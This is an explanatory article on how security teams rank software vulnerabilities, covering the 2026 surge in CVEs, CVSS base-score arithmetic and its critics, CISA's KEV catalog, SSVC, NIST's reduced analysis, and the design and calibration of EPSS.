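# Severity-based vulnerability triage and attackers that chain minor bugs automatically

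## Why vulnerabilities are ranked, and the signals used to rank them

A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do things the system's owner never allowed, such as reading private files or running their own programs. Vulnerability triage means deciding which known flaws to fix first, fix later or leave alone. Most organizations rank these flaws by severity, a score from 0 to 10 assigned to nearly every published flaw. The practice came under strain in 2026, when the yearly count of published flaws more than doubled and researchers showed AI models combining several minor flaws into one serious attack.

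### Flaws, patches and identifiers

Vendors usually fix a flaw by releasing a patch, a corrected version of the software that users install. Until a patch exists, users may have a workaround, a manual change such as switching off the faulty feature. An attacker who takes advantage of a flaw exploits it, and a flaw counts as exploited in the wild once someone has used it in a real attack, not just in a laboratory demonstration. In *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) counts failed attempts as exploitation, even those against a honeypot, a decoy that defenders put online for attackers to find. It does not count scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or publishing code that demonstrates the flaw.

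A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a fix is available, and so usually before anyone has scored it. Ranking is little help at that point because there is no fix to install. Triage would hardly matter if most attacks were of this kind, but Google's threat analysts attributed the rise in exploitation in 2026 to quick attacks with high-risk exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (Greig, 2026, in *Google*).

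Defenders need a common name for each flaw, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system supplies one. A CVE is a publicly catalogued vulnerability with its own identifier, and the term can also mean the identifier itself. For instance, CVE-2014-0160 is the flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library better known as Heartbleed. CISA sponsors the program and the MITRE Corporation, a US non-profit, runs it, but CVE Numbering Authorities issue most identifiers. These are software vendors, open-source projects, research groups and others who volunteer to do this for products within an agreed scope. A record needs only an identifier, a description and one public reference. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards agency NIST, then lists the record, and NIST's analysts have traditionally added a severity score and a list of affected products.

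### More flaws than anyone can fix

The monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset that the research group Epoch AI builds from the CVE records, add up to 47,801 vulnerabilities for 2025 and 109,348 for 2026 up to December 5. Other trackers differ by a few percent. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security staff, gave a much lower median forecast of 59,427 for 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The upper end of FIRST's 90% interval was 117,673, and at November's pace the total will pass that too before the new year.

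Some of the long-run growth in CVE records comes from changes in who can issue them. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, the CVE Program has let more organizations issue identifiers, so the number of records would have grown even if the number of flaws had not. The best-known case is the Linux project, which became a numbering authority in February 2024 and began issuing CVEs for thousands of bug fixes. However, this hardly accounts for a fourfold rise between January and November 2026. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, attributes most of the current flow to people searching code with AI (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

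No organization runs all the software in the catalog, so none faces all 109,348 vulnerabilities. But one CVE may affect thousands of an organization's machines, and each machine needs the patch. A patch can break other programs, so someone has to test it. Installing it often means a restart, which is much more disruptive on a system that runs a hospital ward or a production line than on a laptop. The same few people usually do all of this alongside other duties. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 600 security professionals in which 67% felt they lacked the time to deal with every vulnerability.

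Repair records, like the surveys, suggest that organizations are overstretched. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarizes Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities during 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose to 43 days, even though these flaws have the strongest claim to immediate repair. CISA's page for *BOD 22-01*, a 2021 order to federal agencies, cites an older study in which attackers used 42% of the flaws they ever exploited on the day of disclosure, and 75% within 28 days. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover different years and different flaws, but it suggests that the typical repair arrives after the typical attack has begun, and that the order in which organizations fix flaws matters at least as much as the number waiting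 to be fixed.

### Four signals

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how bad a flaw is by its own properties, on a scale from 0 to 10. The scorer assesses how an attacker could reach the flaw, what access the attack requires, and how much it would harm the system's secrecy, correctness and availability, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a number. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are labeled High, and those from 9.0 up are labeled Critical. Koscinski and colleagues describe CVSS as the most widely used scoring system. Its base score doesn't reflect whether anyone is attacking the flaw. Mertens (2026) makes the standard complaint in *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* that a 9.8 that no one is exploiting in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs are using in a chain, an attack that exploits two or more vulnerabilities in sequence.

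The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also maintains, uses a statistical model trained on past exploitation to estimate each day the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. Most scores are very low. Mertens looked up one 2026 CVE on April 19 and got 0.00018, or about one chance in 5,600, which placed it near the bottom of all scored flaws. EPSS forecasts the behavior of attackers in general. It doesn't account for the damage an attack would do, or for whether the vulnerable machine is behind a firewall or in a place open to the public.

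The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV) is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already used. CISA started it in November 2021 together with an order that federal civilian agencies fix every entry by a deadline, and many other organizations have since adopted it voluntarily. The list is short, with 1,814 entries on December 5, 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*. It is growing, though far more slowly than the total number of CVEs. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions in 2026 up to November 27, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025.

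A flaw enters KEV only if it meets four conditions, which Beardsley, in *KEVology*, sets out from experience as the CISA section chief formerly responsible for the catalog:

- The flaw has a CVE identifier.
- A workable mitigation exists. Usually this is a patch, sometimes a change of settings, and occasionally removal of the product altogether.
- CISA has evidence of actual exploitation, from its own observation or through a reporting channel it trusts. Demonstration code does not suffice.
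- The flaw is relevant to US federal civilian interests. Beardsley reads this broadly enough to take in critical infrastructure and, in some cases, the systems of allies.

CISA's own public page lists only the first three.

Each condition keeps some exploited flaws off the list. Under the mitigation rule, a flaw can be left out because it is hard to fix. Beardsley's example is BlackLotus, a Windows flaw that was still absent from KEV in early 2026 even though the National Security Agency had published a long guide to mitigating it, because CISA could not reasonably tell millions of federal users to stop using Windows. KEV also omits exploitation that nobody has reported to CISA or that its analysts have yet to corroborate, and some vendors are slow to share what they know for fear of embarrassment. VulnCheck keeps a rival list that requires neither a patch nor federal relevance. Zero Day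 Clock, which pools that list with CISA's and others, counted 674 newly listed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, while CISA added 203. A KEV listing is therefore strong evidence that attackers use a flaw, but the lack of one is weak evidence that they don't.

KEV lists flaws that attackers have used, though people tend to take it for a list of the worst flaws in existence. Beardsley filtered the 1,488 entries listed in mid-January 2026 by their CVSS attributes and found that only 483, or 32%, would give an outsider immediate entry to a system without a login or a mistake by a victim.

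The Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads an analyst through a few questions about a flaw to a recommended action instead of a number. In CISA's version, the questions cover whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the exploitation, how much control a successful attack gives, and how much the affected system matters to the organization's mission and to the public. The outcomes, from least to most urgent, are Track (fix the flaw on the normal schedule), Track* (the same, with closer watching), Attend, and Act (fix it as soon as possible and tell the leadership).

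### The severity cutoff

For most of the history of triage, organizations have used a simpler rule, the severity cutoff. They fix everything at or above a given CVSS score first, often 7.0, and let the rest wait. The score usually comes with the vulnerability record and is the same for everyone, and an auditor can check compliance without knowing anything about attackers. Even an organization with two IT staff can follow the rule.

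The rule of treating every CVE that scores 7.0 or more as urgent now selects too many of them. By Epoch AI's counts, 19,605 CVEs met that threshold in 2025, or 41% of the total. In 2026, 54,696 had met it by December 5, which is half of this year's total and more than all the CVEs recorded in 2025. Marking half of all CVEs as urgent leaves much of the triage undone. About 47,600 others scored below 7.0 and went to the back of the queue. The remaining 7,084 had no score in the dataset, so the rule can't rank them.

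NIST used to provide its own severity score for every CVE, including those that arrived with one. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and NIST fell further behind even though it processed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, more than in any earlier year. Since April 15, 2026, it has given priority to a subset of CVEs (NIST, 2026): flaws in KEV, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in software that an executive order defines as critical (The Hacker News, 2026). It has also stopped routinely adding a second score where the submitter supplied one. Severity cutoffs therefore increasingly depend on a single score from whoever issued the CVE, typically the vendor of the faulty product.

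On June 10, CISA (2026) issued a directive that orders federal civilian agencies to prioritize repairs by a mix of factors, including KEV status and whether the machine is publicly exposed. Those agencies no longer have to use CVSS to set priorities, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. The directive binds no one else, so other organizations may still sort by severity. The case for stopping depends on how much worse a severity cutoff performs than the alternatives.

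### How to tell a good rule from a bad one

Triage rules can be compared using the base rate, coverage and efficiency. Suppose an organization has 1,000 vulnerabilities and attackers will exploit 10 of them in the coming year. The base rate is the share of all vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in a given period, which is 1% in this example. A triage rule selects 100 vulnerabilities for early repair, including 6 of the 10 that attackers will exploit. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects, 6 out of 10, or 60%. Efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit, 6 out of 100, or 6%.

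The rule's efficiency of 6% is six times better than chance. Picking 100 flaws at random would catch one exploited flaw on average, for an efficiency of 1% and a coverage of 10%. Fixing all 1,000 would give perfect coverage, but still at 1% efficiency. Loosening a rule generally raises coverage and lowers efficiency, so a fair comparison between rules has to hold one of them, or the amount of work, roughly fixed. Low efficiency wastes staff time, while a gap in coverage may lead to a break-in.

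Estimates of the base rate of exploitation vary, partly because people measure different things. Cornelißen reports VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4%, which has stayed stable as the number of CVEs has grown. CISA's older study found that attackers had ever used under 4% of known flaws, and Mertens gives 5 to 7%. Google's analysts counted only 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August 2026, or about 0.25% of the roughly 57,000 CVEs that Epoch AI records for those months. The estimates depend on the time window and on who is counting, since every count includes only the attacks that somebody noticed. Comparing efficiency figures from different studies means little unless the studies share a base rate.

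Even so, VulnCheck's figure is enough to estimate the maximum efficiency of a severity cutoff. If 1.4% holds for this year's CVEs, attackers are exploiting about 1,530 of them. A cutoff at 7.0 selects 54,696. Even if it caught every exploited flaw, which it won't, its efficiency would be only 2.8%, or about 36 repairs for each flaw that attackers exploit anywhere.

That arithmetic scores a rule by counting each exploited flaw separately. CVSS, EPSS, KEV and SSVC also apply to individual CVEs. A list of medium-rated flaws on one network, each below the line, doesn't show what an attacker could do by combining them. Skilled people have long been able to work that out, given time. Can a rule that considers one flaw at a time still protect anyone when software can combine several?

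## How a CVSS severity score is made

The severity cutoff depends entirely on the CVSS base score, which an analyst produces by answering eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. The latest version of CVSS is 4.0, but according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, the agency's analysts still use version 3.1 when they score a flaw themselves. The version 3.1 formula is simple enough to work through by hand.

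### Eight questions and a formula

Four of the questions are about how hard the flaw is to exploit, three are about the damage, and one, Scope, is about how far the damage reaches. FIRST, which maintains the standard, gives nearly every answer a fixed weight.

| Metric | Question | Answers and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Where must the attacker be? | Network 0.85, Adjacent (same local network) 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
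| Attack Complexity (AC) | Does success depend on conditions outside the attacker's control? | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User Interaction (UI) | Must someone else do something first? | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Can the damage cross a security boundary into another component? | Unchanged, Changed (no weight) |
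| Confidentiality (C) | How much can the attacker read? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much can the attacker alter? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Availability (A) | How far can the attacker disrupt the service? | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If Scope is Changed, a different version of the formula applies, which gives a higher score, and the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50. If Scope is Unchanged, the calculation has three steps:

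- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]
- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, up to a maximum of 10

The result always rounds up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1. A flaw with no impact scores 0. The bracket in the first step combines the three kinds of damage so that each additional kind adds less. One High rating brings the bracket to 0.56, two to 0.81 and three to 0.91. A flaw that exposes all of a system's data therefore gets about 60% of the maximum impact, even if the attacker can't change or interrupt anything.

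CVE-2025-14847, for example, is a flaw in the MongoDB database server that lets an attacker read leftover contents of the server's memory. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-14847* (2025) lists its vector, which abbreviates the eight answers. AV:N, for instance, means the attack works over a network. The attack has low complexity and needs no login or help from a victim. Scope is Unchanged, the loss of confidentiality is High, and there is no loss of integrity or availability.

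The impact subscore is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 1 × 1) = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595, or 3.6 to one decimal place. The exploitability subscore is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, or 3.9. The unrounded subscores add up to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5. That is a High rating, half a point above the usual cutoff.

Any one of three different answers would have put the flaw below the threshold. The score would have been 6.5 if the attacker had needed an ordinary user account, 5.9 if success had depended on conditions outside the attacker's control, and 5.3 if the memory had held only information of limited value.

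FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and knows the target well, and to score a reasonable worst case. But the worst case covers only what the flaw itself lets the attacker do. FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) gives the example of a web server that discloses its administrator's password to an outsider. This flaw has the same vector as the MongoDB flaw, and so the same score of 7.5. The attacker might go on to use the password, but the analyst doesn't know whether there is anywhere to enter it, so FIRST counts only the loss of confidentiality. In another example, a user with an ordinary account on a machine obtains the administrator's password. That user can log back in as the administrator, so all three impacts are High and the score is 7.8. The guide also offers optional advice on scoring a chain, which is not a formal part of the metrics.

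### The metrics that most organizations skip

FIRST designed the base score as the starting point for two adjustments. Temporal metrics, which version 4.0 calls Threat metrics, cover whether working exploit code exists, whether a fix is available and how well confirmed the flaw is. In version 3.1 each one multiplies the base score by a number between 0.91 and 1, so they can never raise it, even when attackers are exploiting the flaw. With an official patch and no exploit code, the MongoDB flaw would fall from 7.5 to 6.5. If attackers then began using reliable code against it, the score would rise only to 7.2. The release of a patch lowers the score just as defenders become able to fix the flaw.

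Environmental metrics let an organization answer the base questions again for its own network and state how much it depends on secrecy, correctness and availability. They can change a score much more. The flaw scores 6.5 on a MongoDB server that only machines on the same local network can reach, and 9.3 on an internet-facing server whose data would be catastrophic to lose.

FIRST acknowledges that scorers typically publish only the base metrics, and Tenable's *CVSSv4 Is Coming* says organizations rarely add the others. Some rules discourage adding them. The payment card industry adopted CVSS in its security standard in 2007, and according to FIRST's guide, merchants must show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more.

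Severity cutoffs still use the base score to rank risk, although FIRST advises against it. In the 2019 guide, FIRST wrote that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". Risk also depends on how likely an attack is and on what the organization would lose, and the base score includes neither. FIRST repeats the advice in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* and urges organizations to add threat and environmental information to the base score.

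### The objection to the arithmetic

Researchers at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, have been prominent critics of CVSS. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports their argument that too many organizations use base scores to determine the risk a flaw poses to them. The group also objects to how the formula treats its inputs, and it made a public case for revision in *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), by Spring, Hatleback and colleagues.

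The answers to the eight questions are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no distances between them. A flaw that needs no privileges is worse than one that needs a basic account, which is worse than one that needs administrator rights, but the categories don't specify how much worse. Adding and multiplying require those distances, so the formula sets them through its weights.

The MongoDB flaw scores 7.5, and FIRST's example of the local user scores 7.8. If the weight for a Local attack were 0.40 instead of 0.55, the order of the categories would not change, since 0.40 still lies between Physical and Adjacent. But the local flaw would drop to 7.3 and fall behind the MongoDB flaw in the queue.

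FIRST says it derived the weights in the CVSS formula from its experts' judgments. Members of its CVSS working group described real vulnerabilities with vectors and sorted them into severity levels. They then worked with the consultancy Deloitte to adjust the formula until it reproduced those levels as closely as possible. FIRST accepts deviations of up to half a point, so a combination that the experts meant to be High can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. A cutoff at 7.0 can therefore exclude a flaw that the designers considered High.

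Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022) tested the fit independently in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, because FIRST hadn't published enough data for anyone to repeat the original exercise. Jonathan Spring was one of the CERT/CC critics. Twelve experts from the CVSS working group judged the relative severity of 66 vectors that together account for 90% of the flaws in the NVD. The researchers merged the judgments by a voting procedure and looked for the scores closest to CVSS that were consistent with the merged ranking. The actual CVSS scores differed from these by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

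This greatly weakens the objection that the weights are arbitrary, at least for common types of flaw. The formula compactly encodes a ranking that the maintainers broadly agree with. Asking them can't establish whether that ranking matches the harm that attackers do.

### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) lists earlier complaints about version 3.1, including that its scale was not granular enough and that it handled human safety and industrial control systems poorly.

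FIRST dropped the old formula in version 4.0. Its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that FIRST sorted about 15 million possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare examples from the groups. FIRST used these comparisons to order the groups, then spread the available scores over that order, with small adjustments inside each group. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* represents the groups as a decision table. The new method answers much of the ordinal objection, since experts now rank whole combinations and the score no longer comes from multiplying a weight for Network by a weight for Low. The output is still a number, though, and nothing guarantees that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 8 to 9. CERT/CC's own alternative, SSVC, which Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021) describe in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, avoids this problem by going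 from categories to a recommended action without converting them to numbers.

According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, the new version drops the Scope metric and rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. It adds a metric called Attack Requirements and divides user interaction into passive and active. New labels show which metrics went into a score: CVSS-B for the base metrics alone, CVSS-BT for base and threat metrics, CVSS-BE for base and environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE for all three. The new version also has six supplemental metrics that never affect the score. One of them, Automatable, records whether an attacker could automate exploitation of the flaw across many targets.

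CVSS 3.1 and 4.0 can give the same flaw different scores. MongoDB's flaw scores 7.5 under 3.1 and 8.7 under 4.0, although the answers describe the same easy attack and the same loss of confidentiality. If an organization sorts a list that mixes the two versions by score, some flaws will rank higher or lower only because of the version the scorer used.

### When analysts disagree

The formula always returns the same score for the same answers, but people give different answers. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 professional CVSS users. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this survey, ratings differed between evaluators and the same evaluator's ratings changed over time. Ambiguous definitions, notably that of Scope, largely caused the inconsistency.

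Scope strongly affects the score. A flaw that lets any logged-in user read all the data on a system over the network scores 6.5 with Scope Unchanged and 7.7 with Scope Changed. Whether the flaw is treated as urgent therefore depends on how the analyst understands a security boundary.

Published scores have the same problem. NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for CERT/CC as of 02/09/2023* (2023) compares two sets of ratings for flaws that CERT/CC had recorded. For CVE-2019-9510, the two sides agreed on how an attack would work, but one rated all three impacts Low and the other rated them all High because the record listed no limiting factors. Under the 3.1 formula, those ratings produce scores of 5.3 and 7.8.

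A second score isn't always better either. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, followed CVE-2025-68613, which had a score of 9.9 from a provider other than NIST a week after publication and a score of 8.8 from NIST by day 30. Changing Scope alone makes the same difference in the score for a full takeover by a logged-in user. CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in March 2026, so the higher score was the more useful warning in this case.

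### Who supplies the score

Since April 2026, NIST has prioritized a subset of CVEs, and it no longer routinely gives second opinions on severity scores. Under the change, announced on April 15, the remaining CVEs stay in the database with the label "Lowest Priority" and are not scheduled for analysis. NIST also moved the backlog that had built up since early 2024 into a "Not Scheduled" category, which includes every unprocessed CVE published before March 1, 2026. It no longer rechecks records after every edit, only when it learns of a change that materially affects its analysis.

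NIST had little choice. Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year earlier. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The agency concedes that its criteria may miss high-impact flaws and invites users to request an analysis by email.

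NIST also doesn't classify the weakness behind an unscheduled flaw or list the affected products. Automated tools can match that list against an organization's inventory, so without it a flaw in a little-known program may be harder to notice. NIST still scores a CVE in its priority groups if the record arrives without a score, and its analysts may step in if they notice that an existing score is unsupported.

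Other organizations supplied most of the scores even before the change. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed the 3.x score available for each CVE 30 days after publication, using NIST's score where one existed.

| Source of the score | CVEs published March 17 to December 31, 2025 | CVEs published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| Other providers | 62.8% | 59.7% |
| No usable score | 17.6% | 8.0% |

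"Other providers" are mostly the organizations that issue the CVEs, along with some authorized publishers that add data to other people's records. They supplied scores for about three-quarters of the scored CVEs in 2025 and two-thirds in early 2026. NIST's share rose between the two periods, but the April change should lower it, and both periods end before that change could have had much effect.

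AKAOMA's *CVE-2025-14847 Vulnerability Analysis & Exploit Details* (2025) lists MongoDB itself as the source of the flaw's 7.5 score. FIRST considers vendors well placed to score their own products because they usually have the most accurate information about a flaw. But vendors also have a commercial reason to prefer low scores, and NIST no longer routinely checks their scores for flaws outside its priority groups.

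### Why so many flaws share a score

Even perfectly consistent scoring would leave a queue mostly unsorted, because many vectors share the same score. The eight questions allow 2,592 vectors, but a score between 0 and 10 with one decimal place can take at most 101 values. That is an average of more than 25 vectors per value, and FIRST notes that the formula never produces some values.

More decimal places would hardly help distinguish flaws, because 66 vectors account for 90% of the NVD. Thousands of flaws therefore have identical answers to all eight questions, and identical answers give identical scores at any precision. Version 4.0 has finer questions, and the answers listed in Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* allow 104,976 base vectors, but these still share the same 101 possible scores.

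The largest group of CVEs with the same score is near the top of the scale, where telling flaws apart matters most for a severity cutoff. If an outsider can take complete control of a system over the network with no login and no help from a victim, every metric has its maximum weight. With Scope Unchanged, the impact is then 5.873 and the exploitability 3.887, and the total rounds up to 9.8. A flaw can score higher only if its Scope is Changed. In the data that Martinuz and Ceravolo collected for 2025, 3,743 of 38,368 CVEs scored exactly 9.8, and in the first quarter of 2026 it was 1,434 of 15,141. If that share has held, about 10,000 of this year's CVEs score 9.8.

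A team that could examine 5% of the new CVEs in early 2026 would have had room for 758. Only 169 scored above 9.8, which left 589 places for the 1,434 flaws tied at 9.8. Choosing among them requires a rule other than the score. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave priority to the earliest published, and the places ran out among the flaws published on February 11, so any 9.8 published later in the quarter missed the list.

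## How EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, which gives another way to rank flaws that tie on CVSS. A special interest group at FIRST has developed the system since 2020. Empirical Security, a company whose staff helped create EPSS, generates the scores that FIRST publishes, according to the company's *EPSS Models*.

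### What counts as exploitation

EPSS counts any attempt to exploit a vulnerability as exploitation, whether or not it succeeds and even if the targeted machine doesn't have the flaw. The evidence comes from organizations that run large networks of sensors. Some sensors are honeypots, and others are intrusion detection systems, which compare activity with signatures, the known patterns of particular attacks. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) lists four sources for version 3 of the model: Fortinet, AlienVault, GreyNoise and the Shadowserver Foundation.

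For each CVE and each day, the developers record a 1 if any source reported exploitation activity and a 0 if none did. From July 2016 to December 2022, they collected 6.4 million reports of this activity, covering 12,243 vulnerabilities, or 6.4% of all those published.

EPSS counts far more flaws as exploited than CISA's KEV catalog, which has roughly 1,800 entries. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports exploitation activity for around 12,000 CVEs every month. The EPSS sensors also can't distinguish an attacker from a researcher testing the same flaw, though Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity. A 5% EPSS score therefore doesn't mean a 5% chance that CISA will list the flaw.

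EPSS uses a KEV listing as one more fact about a flaw, not as evidence of exploitation. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that exploitation comes in bursts, so the developers need to know which days it happened on. A KEV entry gives only the date when CISA added the flaw.

### The features

A feature is a fact about a flaw that the model can use to make its prediction. Version 3 had 1,477 of them.

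| Kind of information | Features | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | 1,096 | Whose product has the flaw |
| Weakness type | 188 | The class of programming mistake |
| Description | 147 | Phrases such as "remote attacker" or "code execution" |
| References | 17 | How many web pages the CVE record links to, and of what kind |
| CVSS metrics | 15 | The answers to the base questions |
| Security tools | 4 | Whether common testing tools can check for the flaw |
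| Published exploit code | 3 | Whether code is in Exploit-DB, GitHub or Metasploit |
| Public lists | 3 | Whether the flaw is in KEV or on two other lists |
| Social media | 3 | Mentions on Twitter in the past 7, 30 and 90 days |
| Age | 1 | Days since publication |

CVSS is one of the inputs to EPSS, but the training data determine how much each answer matters. Published exploit code influenced version 3's scores more than any other category in the table. The most influential single feature was the number of references in the CVE record, which roughly measures how much attention a flaw has received.

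Many of the features EPSS uses came from the NVD, so gaps there affect EPSS. More than 73,000 older flaws had only CVSS version 2 scores, so the developers trained a separate neural network to estimate their version 3 vectors. It got the whole vector right about 75% of the time. Version 4 of EPSS can fall back on data from the organizations that issue CVEs or add to their records. This fallback has mattered more since NIST cut back its analysis in April 2026.

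### From features to a probability

The first version was small enough to run in a spreadsheet. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, used logistic regression on 16 features. Each feature adds a fixed amount to a running total or subtracts one from it, and a formula converts the total into a probability:

Probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

One example is BlueKeep, a flaw in Microsoft's Remote Desktop that attackers could use to run their own code on a machine remotely. EPSS starts every flaw at a score of −6.18. BlueKeep gains 2.44 for being in a Microsoft product, 1.50 for published exploit code, 2.00 for the inclusion of that code in an attack toolkit, 2.42 for its ten references, 0.57 for code execution and 0.23 for being remote. The total is 2.98, which gives a 95% chance of exploitation within 12 months of publication. Without the two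 exploit-code features, the total would be −0.52 and the chance would be 37%.

In a model like this, published exploit code adds 1.50 whether the flaw is in Windows or in a program that hardly anyone runs. The developers switched to gradient-boosted decision trees in version 2 so that the effect of one factor could depend on others. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether exploit code exists and then whether the vendor is Microsoft, and each path through the questions ends in a number. The first tree makes rough predictions, and each later tree trains on the errors that remain. Version 3 does this for 65 rounds. The model then converts the sum of the trees' numbers into a probability.

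The drawback of the change is that nobody can explain a score by adding up a short list of numbers, so Jacobs and colleagues estimated each feature's influence with a separate statistical method. They also tried a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, but it did slightly worse than the trees.

The developers train EPSS on 12 months of history. To test version 3, they trained it on data from November 2021 to October 2022, scored every CVE as it stood on December 1, and compared the scores with the exploitation activity that sensors recorded over the next 30 days, which the model had not seen. They chose a 30-day window because it matches the patching cycle of most companies. Version 1's 12-month forecast was of little use to a team deciding what to fix this month.

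The daily calculation does not include whether attackers have recently exploited the flaw. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives two reasons. First, sensor companies sell this information, and a score that jumped whenever attacks began would reveal it. Second, past exploitation predicts future exploitation so well that the model would come to depend on it and would give very low scores to flaws whose attacks the sensors had missed.

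A flaw can be under attack and still have a low EPSS score. FIRST advises that evidence of active exploitation should override EPSS, which it says "works best just below the obvious."

### How to read a score

An EPSS score is a probability, so it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about one in ten flaws that score 10% should have exploitation activity in the next 30 days. Jacobs and colleagues compared version 3's predictions with the outcomes and found a close match across the range. They also reported a Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, of 0.0162, where 0 is perfect. But low Brier scores are easy to get when events are rare. Sensors recorded activity for about 4% of CVEs in the test month, so a forecast of 4% for every flaw would have scored about 0.04. The model did much better than that, but it was not as close to perfect as its score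 makes it look.

EPSS scores can also be combined, unlike CVSS scores, because they are probabilities. If a server has 100 flaws that each score 1%, the chance that at least one of them will have exploitation activity is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%, provided the flaws are independent. Jacobs and colleagues suggest this calculation for a laptop, a network or a whole company. However, the result is the chance that a sensor somewhere will record an attempt, not the chance that anyone will attack that server.

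FIRST publishes each probability with a percentile, which is the share of all scored CVEs with the same score or a lower one. Romanosky and Jacobs report in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning* that a probability of 10% was at about the 88th percentile in March 2022, because most flaws score so low. Someone who mistook that percentile for the probability would think a flaw with a 10% chance of exploitation had an 88% chance. A percentile also depends on which CVEs are being compared. The same flaw might rank much lower among the CVEs on one company's network, while its probability would stay the same.

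FIRST recommends quoting both the probability and the percentile, as in "15.3% (92nd)", and does not set an official cutoff. Romanosky and Jacobs argue that any cutoff would separate nearly identical flaws. A cutoff of 0.5, for example, would treat flaws scored 0.499 and 0.501 as differently as flaws scored 0.001 and 0.999. An organization with few staff may want a high cutoff, and one that can't tolerate a break-in may want a low one.

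EPSS recalculates its scores daily from new information, and they can change quickly. Martinuz and Ceravolo reconstructed the history of CVE-2025-68613, the flaw that NIST scored lower than another provider. Its EPSS score rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 63.8% at 30 days, well before CISA added the flaw to KEV.

### What each version changed

| Version | Scores published from | Main changes |
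|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2021 | Logistic regression on 16 features, with a 12-month window |
| 2 | February 2022 | Boosted trees, 1,164 features, a 30-day window and central daily scoring |
| 3 | March 2023 | More sources of exploitation data and 1,477 features |
| 4 | March 2025 | Malware activity and detections on individual machines count as exploitation; mentions on hundreds of websites become features |
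| 5 | June 15, 2026 | Better optimization and calibration, and better detection of published exploit code |

Anyone could enter an unpublished flaw into the version 1 spreadsheet. Version 2 introduced central scoring, and since then EPSS has scored only flaws with a CVE identifier, which excludes most zero-days.

A new version of EPSS can change a flaw's score even when the threat has not changed. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213*, a page on a site that tracks score histories, shows that flaw's score rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on June 15, 2026, the day version 5 took over. The new model probably caused the increase. An organization with a fixed EPSS cutoff should check after each release how many flaws now meet it.

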